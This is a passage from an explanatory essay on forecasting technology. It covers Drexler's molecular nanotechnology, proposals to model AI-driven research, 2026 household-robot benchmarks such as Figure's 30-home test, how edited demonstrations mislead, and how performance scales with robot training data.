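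The US Congress asked the National Research Council for an official view. The Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, concluded that molecules can assemble themselves into useful materials and moderately complex devices. In self-assembly, parts drift together at random and stay where they fit. Nothing corrects mistakes, so large products usually contain some. If one placement in a million goes wrong, a product with a million atoms is perfect 37% of the time, but one with ten million is perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's machines would guide the parts into place and could discard bad ones. The committee thought the machines would still need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency.

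The committee accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science, and didn't identify an error in them. It suggested that his work might belong with Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 paper or with studies of space elevators, which would haul cargo into orbit along a cable. But it concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency that such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the models.

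Comparing Drexler's argument with Tsiolkovskiy's argument about rockets shows how something can be calculated but not predicted. Tsiolkovskiy's argument depended mainly on the exhaust speed, which he could estimate from the measured heat of burning hydrogen. Goddard could then measure exhaust speeds in a laboratory by firing a small steel chamber and watching it recoil. Drexler's argument depends on long sequences of reactions that nobody had performed, each with an error rate that nobody had measured. It uses physical laws as well tested as Tsiolkovskiy's, but a wrong approximation could go unnoticed in many more places, and a small error in one step might ruin the product.

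Drexler thinks the lack of agreement about feasibility has slowed progress, while Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. Both could be true, and it is hard to tell how much each has slowed progress because nobody has run the large, focused programme that Drexler wants.

Laboratory work has made some of the steps more credible. By 2004, before the committee reported, scientists in Australia had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Researchers have since become good at *DNA origami*, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that they could set to produce any one of four versions of a product. They had to add chemicals at each stage to operate it, so it was far slower than a million operations per second. These experiments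 show precise control of small structures and individual reactions, but they don't show that a factory could work at the speed and error rate Drexler's design needs, or that the soft machines can build the hard ones.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts nearly all of Drexler's physics but criticises him for expecting the technology to arrive suddenly. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, he guesses that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, those percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years. The National Research Council made a similar calculation for the machines that print circuits on chips. If the smallest details kept halving in size every five years, factories would be working at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the pace of progress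 that don't come from physics.

### What living things prove

The calculation is sometimes unnecessary, because anything living things already do, including washing dishes, must be physically possible. Human hands show that something small, soft and strong can handle a wet glass, and that a brain using about 20 watts can control it. But people can't manufacture hands the way bodies do, by growing them from a single cell. A hand also has roughly 17,000 touch sensors and skin that repairs itself, while a robot's fingers wear out. A robot might not need anything so good, though, since a simple gripper and a well-designed dish rack could be enough.

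Hands are also not evidence of when a robot will be able to do the chores. They will exist whether or not that happens by 2035, so for somebody who already accepts that such a robot is physically possible, the existence of hands has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the probability of a robot doing the chores by then.

Fast-breeding insects come up in arguments about how quickly robots could build more robots, but Denain and Ho call the comparison weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, so a machine that can see, fly and find food can also copy itself within a couple of weeks. But flies eat fruit, which contains sugars and other complicated molecules that plants have already made, while a robot factory would have to start from ore and sand, or buy its motors and chips from other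 factories that also need time to grow. The record of real robot production is a more direct guide than the growth of insect populations.

Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so the three-hour doubling time in Drexler's proposal can't be dismissed as too quick for any physical system. But bacteria only make more bacteria, which are soft and wet and can tolerate their many small errors. Copying also takes more equipment than it may seem to. The bacterial ribosome, which builds proteins, consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules. It can assemble itself in a test tube if someone supplies the parts, but the National Research Council notes that other ribosomes have to make those proteins first. Anyone who claims that a machine copies itself should say which parts are supplied ready-made.

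### Adding assumptions about AI

Exploratory engineers leave out the date partly because they don't know who will do the work. Some people expect AI to do it, and very quickly. Denain and Ho quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho think people have studied how capable the AI might become but have mostly neglected how hard these particular things are to build. In July 2026 they proposed that some researchers fill the gap in three steps:

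1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

In the second step, which is new, researchers would vary the assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Suppose a technology needs ten years of thinking followed by ten years of experiments. AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people would cut the total from 20 years to just over 10. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save only about one more month. At that point, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether AI can do fewer experiments or run more of them at once.

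Denain and Ho give *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) as an example of ordinary exploratory engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a plan for taking planets apart to build a *Dyson sphere*, a vast array of collectors around the sun. The launches would take about as much energy as the sun gives off in six hours. They concluded that the project was feasible given certain technological assumptions, "such as improved automation". That phrase covers machines that can dismantle a planet and copy themselves with hardly any human help, and developing those machines is most of the difficulty. Denain and Ho's proposal would require an explanation of what the automation can do and how long it would take to develop.

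Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis that already does this. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size on a timescale of weeks. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so a system growing that fast on its own power would need panels that take far less energy to make. Binder also assumes the robot labour, so his result is not evidence that such robots are coming.

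One objection to the whole proposal is that nobody can model an AI much cleverer than its designers. Denain and Ho reply with another lower bound. If a billion AIs only as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This is sound as long as the smarter AIs have the same laboratories and materials, and permission to use them. A finding that expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't show that smarter ones would too, but people would then know which extra ability they were arguing about.

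Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such exercises to be useful. Denain and Ho cite Tsiolkovskiy and the writer Arthur C. Clarke in response. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television around the world through three satellites about 19 years before it was practical. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures.

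The failures are unusually hard to count because a claim without a date can almost never be shown to be false, even though it can come true. Nobody has built a space elevator, for example, but its supporters can always say that somebody will. To get a fair success rate, a historian would have to collect every detailed design from some period, such as 1900 to 1960, including the forgotten ones, and check how many worked within 50 years. Without such a study, we know from the rocket and the satellite that the method can succeed, but not how often.

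The household robot in the running example already has the concrete definition that Denain and Ho ask for. For their second step, suppose that a million AI engineers, each as good as the best human robot designers, start work on it in 2028. They could quickly produce designs and test them in simulation, but somebody would still have to make the parts, test the robot's hands until they wear out, and try the robot in enough unfamiliar homes. The robot would arrive well before the end of 2035 if that work took three years, but even a million engineers would miss the date if it took ten. Both estimates depend on those engineers existing by 2028.

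## What robots can do now and how much a demonstration proves

In early 2026, robots could pick items off warehouse shelves with more than 99% reliability, but apart from specialised cooking machines, none had made a plate of pasta. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, surveyed this uneven progress for Epoch AI. They graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, using whichever machine did each task best. They left out most of today's industrial robots, because those follow a script or a remote operator. Their five grades were:

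- *Early research stage*: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots have shown most of the required abilities fairly reliably, in controlled settings.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or a narrow role.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially, to the quality and safety standards of the field.

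| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in buildings designed around the robot |
| Package sorting | Validated in lab | About 95% | A quarter of human speed | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | A fifth of human speed for towels, a tenth or less for jeans | Some new homes and garments |
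| Cable insertion | Significant limits in lab | 100% in one test with rigid connectors | 27 seconds per connector | Not shown inside a computer case |
| Furniture assembly | Early research | No figure | No figure | Not shown |
| Cooking | Early research | Mostly unclear | About half human speed | Not shown |

Navigation did better than most of these, and robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes. A robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

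### Warehouses and factories

The picking figure comes from interviews with roboticists about machines such as Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage. Vulcan can handle a book or a bag of sweets, but it works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't manage. In the running example, a call for help would count as a failure.

The package-sorting result comes from Figure, an American humanoid maker. It published an uncut hour of one robot turning boxes to expose their barcodes and flattening plastic packages so that a scanner could read them. *Amerykanie pokazali coś, co mnie niepokoi* (Kowal, June 2026) describes a later, longer test in which a Figure robot worked around the clock. A day-long run is better evidence of endurance than an hour, but to judge reliability we also need to know how many items the robot handled and how many it got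 wrong.

Generalist, another robotics company, announced a model called GEN-1 in April. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. If the 99% reliability holds up in customers' factories, some of this work could soon move up a grade or two. But a household can't keep giving the robot the same boxes, as a factory can.

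For cable insertion, Rivière and Denain wanted a robot to connect three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer, which then had to start up. No robot had tried this. The nearest commercial work was at the Chinese battery maker CATL, which claimed that humanoids plugged connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That is impressive because the attached cables bend and sag, but battery packs are easier to reach into than a cramped computer case. Google DeepMind's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, achieved 89.6% on precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, also outside a computer case, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

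Furniture assembly is much further behind. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person did all the screwing, and one plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Screwing seems to be hard for robots. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports from the company's charts that Gemini Robotics 2, using a five-fingered hand, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

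### Household chores

Laundry folding has the strongest record of any household task, mostly because of commercial laundries. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot folded napkins at about 60% of a person's speed. But the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so their estimate implies that a person takes about a minute to fold one.

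A family's laundry is more varied. The start-up Physical Intelligence had a model that could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and its *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor that can use skills on a different robot. The company had never recorded the second robot, a pair of heavy industrial arms, folding laundry, but the new model used it to fold T-shirts about as successfully as expert human operators controlling those arms for the first time. The skill did transfer, but between robots rather than between homes. Google DeepMind (2026) reports similar transfer for a smaller model, which reached success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% on two unfamiliar robots after some extra training on each.

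Cooking demonstrations have usually left the difficult parts to people. One robot that cooks meat for professional chefs receives its ingredients already peeled and cut. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used several rounds of this coaching to train a version that needed no coach. This suggests a fairly easy way to teach a robot to use new appliances, although a person still has to coach it first.

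Rivière and Denain graded kitchen cleaning and taking out the rubbish as "significant limits in lab". Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it handled only the larger items, not forks or knives. Nobody had shown a robot closing a rubbish bag. Gemini Robotics 2 has since tied one in 44% of attempts. It also picked things up from the floor 45.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% from a shelf, which matters for tidying because much household mess is on the floor. Parada acknowledges in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that the robots still need to move faster.

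### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The closest thing to a test of the running example took place in September 2026. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict scoring. For example, the robot got no credit for putting away toys unless it put away all 13 to 15, and it failed if a person had to step in even once for safety.

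The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version not first trained on Figure's large collection of recordings of people succeeded in only 9%. With 420 attempts, chance alone could easily shift the 56% by five points either way. With only 30 homes, the uncertainty is larger if some were much harder than others.

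Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, though the homes, towels, toys and bedding were new to it. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) also reports that a person handed the robot the basket for the toys, and that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

A robot that succeeded at 56% of its chores and had eight to do each day would finish them all on about one day in 100. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, wonders whether Figure could reach 95% in a few more months, though that success rate would still not cover the dishes, the bathroom or the rubbish.

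In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is much worse than Figure's 56% but doesn't contradict it, because any such average depends on which tasks are included. Gemini Robotics 2 averages 49% on its five published tests with one five-fingered hand, but the individual results range from 32% for using a dustpan to 92% for unscrewing the bulb, so the average is not a reliable guide to how often the robot would succeed at other tasks.

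### Language models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether the AI models behind chatbots could run robots themselves. The researchers tested Anthropic's own Claude models and several competitors, using a simulated humanoid, four-legged robot and arm, a few simpler machines, and one real four-legged robot.

They also varied how the model controlled the robot. The model could command the motors step by step, write a control program, train a new controller, or direct a *policy*, a separate neural network already trained to turn instructions and camera images into movements.

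The researchers gave the arm kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received pictures and force-sensor readings, but not the locations of the objects. Models that chose every movement themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, although newer ones generally got further before failing. The researchers then added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 6% to 32%, because much of its difficulty had been in locating things.

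In another test, the models supervised a policy called MolmoAct, and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. They did far better than they had alone, but all of them did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor, partly because they overruled good movements. Supervision helped more on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of those.

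Walking was harder. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though several wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds. When a pretrained policy handled the walking, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks.

The simulated results make the models look more capable than they are in one respect, because the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed each command. Balancing a real legged robot would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds. The delay matters less for an arm bolted to a table, because it can stay still between commands.

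The tests on the real robot were few and informal, but they showed that the models often misjudged where things were. No model completed even one loop of the office corridors. One model judged that a small rubbish bin was safely to the left, but the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another mistook the reflection of its target table in a glass door for the table itself, and the robot charged at the door until someone stopped it.

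Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model by itself will understate what it can do as part of a complete robot. Claims about the future also depend on the model's role in the robot. "A language model will control household robots" could mean that the model sets the force in every finger, which looks far off, or that it chooses which cupboard a trained policy should open, which is much closer.

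### What a video can hide

Most people learn about robots from videos, and even an honest video can give the wrong impression.

The most serious fact a demonstration can leave out is that a remote operator was involved. Rivière and Denain thought that 1X's humanoid Neo did not appear to be acting autonomously in a video of it watering plants. Robots can also still need remote help in regular use. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but noted that many unusual situations still required a remote operator.

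A robot's speed is easier to check if the company states it. Videos of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times normal speed. In SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones in their case, the speed-up varies, so viewers can't easily work out how slow the robot was.

Editing hides failures. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time and the company films ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Retries within a take are less of a problem than hidden failures. When Figure's robot failed to grasp the last object in one room, it tried again from a different angle, as a householder would want. But trying again doesn't help if the robot drops a glass and breaks it, and viewers need to know how often it needs a second attempt.

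A demonstration may also take place in a setting that makes the task easier. In a training warehouse, Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but without walking anywhere or taking the bag out of an indoor bin first.

Training on the same objects that appear in a demonstration is the hardest thing to spot. In one Physical Intelligence video, a robot turned a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on that lock. The task came from a challenge whose creator told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple robots with cameras could do. He explained that someone guides the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings. The magazine's headline says that robots "beat" his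 test in months. Physical Intelligence's attempts at the challenge had an average reliability of about 52%, so "beat" here means that the robots could do the tasks, but not reliably.

Companies may not know exactly what is in their own robots' training data. After the air fryer test, Physical Intelligence searched its data at length and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material from a public collection. Those recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test, so the result is still impressive, but it would have been false to claim that the training data contained no air fryers. Figure used both AI and human reviewers to check that the data for the three chores did not include its test objects.

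Outside testing would solve many of these problems, but it needs robots, space and people to reset the room after every attempt. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes a cheaper system called RoboArena, which compares robot policies in pairs and ranks them like chess players. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to judge these comparisons often didn't finish the ones assigned to them. This leaves the system open to misuse, because a team could abandon any comparison its own policy was losing.

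### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a robot does 300 chores without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be about 1%. If the rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a robot fails at a rate of p per chore, its chance of completing n chores without a failure falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. That is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, and for 300 chores it is about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

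A robot would need about 60 successes in a row to show that it is at least 95% reliable at chores, and about 3,000 to show that it is 99.9% reliable. The test chores also have to resemble the ones we care about. A trial with 300 plates in one kitchen is a good test of how the robot performs in that kitchen, but it covers only one home. A robot could succeed every time in 27 of 30 homes and fail every time in the other three, perhaps because they have dark floors. Its average success rate would be 90%, which would be wrong for every one of the 30 homes.

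Small failure rates add up within a single chore, as they do over a day of chores. If clearing a kitchen takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of attempts. To reach 95%, it must get each step right about 99.7% of the time. The living-room task in Figure's test involved collecting 14 toys. If its success rate was the test's average of 56%, a 4% chance of failure on each toy would be enough to explain it.

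Retries can make success much more likely. If the robot notices every mistake and gets one more try with the same 99% chance, a step fails only once in 10,000 times, and all 20 steps succeed 99.8% of the time. So the ability to notice and repair mistakes may help more than slightly better hands. Retrying doesn't help when the first mistake breaks something, or when the robot repeats the mistake for the same reason.

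### Updating on a video and on a test

Suppose a company says its new robot already meets the running example's standard, and someone gives this a 10% chance of being true. That may be high given Figure's 56%, but all the probabilities here are illustrative.

The company releases an edited video of the robot cleaning a house. Such a video might have a 90% chance of appearing if the robot meets the standard and a 50% chance if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The probability that the robot meets the standard rises to about 17%.

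Suppose the robot instead passes an independent test in homes it has never seen. A robot that meets the standard has an 80% chance of passing, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance. A pass is therefore 16 times as likely if the robot meets the standard, which raises the probability that it does to 64%.

Those inputs are realistic for a fairly large test. For example, a robot might attempt one chore in each of 100 homes and pass if it fails six times or fewer. A robot that is exactly 95% reliable would pass about 77% of the time. One that is 90% reliable would pass 12% of the time, and one that is 85% reliable would hardly ever pass. Requiring a perfect record would be a mistake, because a robot that is 95% reliable would then pass less than 1% of the time.

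A company that has made nine edited videos will probably make a tenth whether its robot is good or not, so the tenth has a ratio close to 1. Counting each of the ten as fresh evidence, with a ratio of 1.8, would wrongly raise someone's estimate from 10% to over 97% without any failure counts or independent tests. A second independent test in different homes would add much more than another video.

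### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against a claim only as far as it should have appeared by now if the claim were true. But a bad robot can sometimes pass a test by luck, so the likelihood ratio for not seeing some piece of evidence E has to allow for that too:

> (1 − P(E if the claim is true)) / (1 − P(E if the claim is false))

We can again start with a 10% probability that the same company's robot meets the standard. Two years after the launch, with robots in customers' homes, there might be a 70% chance that someone would have published a test it passed if it meets the standard, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If no one has published such a test, the ratio is 0.3/0.95 and the probability falls to about 3%.

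How much a missing transfer result matters also depends on who hasn't reported one. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless someone has shown it. That advice is especially good when judging rich companies, which can afford to rent houses for testing and would gain a lot from a good result. A university laboratory with one robot arm and no money for a month of testing may have a robot that transfers well, and the lack of a test is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

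How much a missing demonstration proves also depends on whether anyone has tried. When Rivière and Denain wrote, no one had tried to get a robot to wire up the inside of a computer, so the absence of a success was only weak evidence that robots couldn't do it. Many companies had published videos of robots cooking, and any of them would have been glad to show a robot making a whole meal from raw ingredients. The absence of such a video was stronger evidence that this was still too hard.

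The same rule applies when a demonstration shows no failures. A two-minute edited video would probably contain none whether the robot was excellent or terrible, so we learn almost nothing from their absence. A bad robot would almost certainly fail at some point in four hours of uncut work in unfamiliar homes, so a recording of that work with no failures would be strong evidence that the robot is good.

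## Predicting later robots from present ones

In September 2026, Figure's robot succeeded at 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. To extrapolate when a robot will reach 95%, we need comparable success rates from several years, a cause that will keep driving the improvement, and some reason to expect no barrier before 95%. Training data and investment are growing quickly, which is a strong cause of improvement. But robotics has very few comparable measurements, and experts disagree about the barriers.

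### A trend with two points

Researchers can give old and new language models the same questions and draw trend lines that cover many years. Robots are harder to compare because the old machine may no longer work, somebody has to reset the room after every attempt, and each company picks its own chores and scoring. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that success rates usually come from tens or hundreds of attempts, which leaves each rate with a wide margin of error.

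Simulated tests are easier to repeat than physical ones. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest, AI systems control a simulated two-armed robot doing household tasks. A completed task scores 1, and an unfinished one scores the fraction of its goals that the robot achieved. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare comparison of the team's earlier robot model with its successor. The earlier model won in 2025 with 0.260 on 50 tasks, and a year later the successor scored 0.371 on the same tasks with 25% less time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.619 on those tasks for a system built around AI agents.

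We can extend these scores to 0.95 by adding the same number of points each year, or by treating the score as a probability and multiplying its odds by the same factor each year.

| Scores used | Same points each year | Same factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.260 to 0.371 (same team) | Early 2032 | Mid-2033 |
| 0.260 to 0.619 (2025 winner to agent system) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The dates span nearly six years, and nobody can tell from two points which curve is right. The scores also include partial credit. The system that scored 0.619 made all its attempts in a simulator and fully completed only 41% of them.

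### How performance grows with data

Much of the case for rapid progress rests on *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large, varied collection of recordings before anyone teaches it a particular task. Researchers then look for a *scaling law*, a formula that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes one of the broadest tests on real robots. Its developers trained four versions of a model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings. They gave each version ten attempts at each of 100 short tasks, such as pouring and stacking, with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar scenes. On the main robot, the success rate rose with training hours, from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. All four started from the same model parts, already trained on more than 30,000 hours of data, so the 17.1% result doesn't show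 what 300 hours can do alone.

Video of people is cheaper to collect than robot recordings, and it seems to help too. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn on people's heads. Their fitted relation is

> L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the average squared error when the model predicts hand movements in new videos. The paper gives D in hours, but it has to be in thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would be negative over most of the range. The formula fits the five measurements almost perfectly, but it can't hold as the data grows indefinitely, because at about 3 million hours it gives an error of zero, which would mean predicting every movement exactly.

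*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) gives a formula for success rate, SR = a + b log₁₀(H), where H is hours of human video. As H increased from 100 to 50,000, success in unfamiliar scenes on a simulated benchmark rose from 49.1% to 73.2%, or about nine points for every tenfold increase. In familiar scenes it stayed between 87% and 89%. More video improved transfer to unfamiliar scenes, but something else was causing the failures in roughly a tenth of familiar-scene attempts, which matters a good deal for a standard of 95% success.

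Two other studies found that success on real robots did not level off as data increased. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), success in new conditions rose in line with the logarithm of the amount of data, from 200 to 3,000 hours. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four tasks requiring dexterous hands rose with every addition of human video, up to 7,831 hours.

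Model size matters as well. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving as training continued, while models with seven billion kept getting better. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings, and fitted the error on a new task as

> L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

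Here D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. Doubling the data divides the error by 2^α. This is again an error in predicting movements, which *Physical AI* warns is a weak guide to success. In one study, the version with the lowest error did significantly worse on the task than the best version. However, Generalist found that real-robot success improved with pretraining. The Robot Report adds that Generalist's next model, GEN-1, needed only one hour of robot data per task to reach its 99%, compared with 64% for earlier models.

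### How much data would 95% take?

*GE-Act 2.0* shows that a scaling curve may be little help in predicting dates. Raising the success rate from 44.1% to 95% requires multiplying the odds of success by 24. Across the four versions, each tenfold increase in data multiplied the odds by about 1.9. At that rate, reaching 95% would take roughly 2 billion hours of data.

The developers also compared different skills within the largest version. Skills with ten times as much data had about seven times the odds of success. Wiping had 824 hours of data and succeeded 77% of the time, while sweeping had 65 hours and succeeded 3% of the time. If adding data to a skill had the same effect, reaching 95% success would take only about 1.3 million hours of data.

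Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours of data a week in late 2025. At that pace, 1.3 million hours would take two and a half years, and 2 billion hours would take nearly 4,000 years. The lower figure may be too optimistic, because people may have recorded more of the skills that are easy for robots. The higher one doesn't account for better training methods or practice on the particular task, which seems to have helped GEN-1 a great deal.

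Cheaper equipment should speed up the collection of training data. *Physical AI* puts the price of a complete remote-controlled, two-armed system at about $20,000, and that of a handheld gripper that records movements without a robot at a few hundred dollars. Three people using such grippers collected 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. Varied data seems to help more than a larger amount of data. In another study, four people spent an afternoon collecting data for two tasks, and robots trained on it succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

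The robots themselves may not get cheaper at the same rate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Rodney Brooks's guess that prices might fall only by a factor of four, because robots must still be strong enough to lift real objects. That would bring Morgan Stanley's $200,000 humanoid down to $50,000. The running example has no price limit, so cheaper hardware matters to that claim mainly as a source of data.

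### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks made the best-known case for a barrier in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids mostly on video of people using their hands, hoping that data would work for robots as it had for speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots. Brooks replied that those successes depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Video doesn't capture touch, and nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay it.

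To show how much touch matters, Brooks described an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concluded that video alone can't teach dexterity, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

*EgoScale* is probably the best evidence against this. Its robot had hands with 22 controllable joints and relied on cameras, without touch sensors. Its tasks included separating a single card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The robot therefore improved without touch, but this is well short of human dexterity learned from video, because the developers also gave it up to 100 remotely controlled demonstrations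 of each task and the score includes partial credit.

Brooks had also cited a challenge of fifteen hard tasks created by his colleague Benjie Holson, who later admitted underestimating simple robots. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though it took her four times as long. Being that slow would be a serious problem for a company selling humanoids as replacement workers, but a household robot could wash the dishes at that pace and still meet the running example's standard.

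There is better evidence that precision could be a barrier. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to push a peg into a hole. With 10 mm of clearance, ten times as many demonstrations cut the failure rate by a factor of about five. With 4 mm, they cut it by only a third. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

> log N = m / (P − c) + n

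where P is the clearance, m and n are constants, and c is the finest precision the whole system can achieve, about 2.4 mm here. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without limit. Adding a camera at the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered c. Brooks is therefore right that sensors can matter more than extra data, but the missing sensor isn't always touch.

### The 100,000-year gap

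Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will do so soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The largest collection of data from remotely controlled robots that he knew of covered about one year.

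He doubts that simulation or online video can fill the gap. Simulators are unreliable when robots handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are very hard to recover from flat images.

Generalist's 270,000 hours amount to 31 years of data, and it adds 10,000 hours, or more than a year, every week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. If the collection doubled every year instead, it would reach that size in about 12 years, in late 2037.

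But nobody has shown that robots need 100,000 years of data. Robot models can start from vision-language models that already recognise a plate, and the robot in the running example only has to do a few kinds of chores, whereas language models are trained on everything people write about. An hour of reading also contains very different information from an hour of robot movement, so Goldberg's comparison shows that robot data is scarce but not how much would be enough.

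His own solution is to make robots reliable with conventional engineering, put them to work early, and learn from what they do. His company, Ambi Robotics, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way, producing 200,000 hours of data, according to MIT LIDS. Most of that data is about packages, though, and a household robot would have to be fairly useful before families would let it collect data in their homes.

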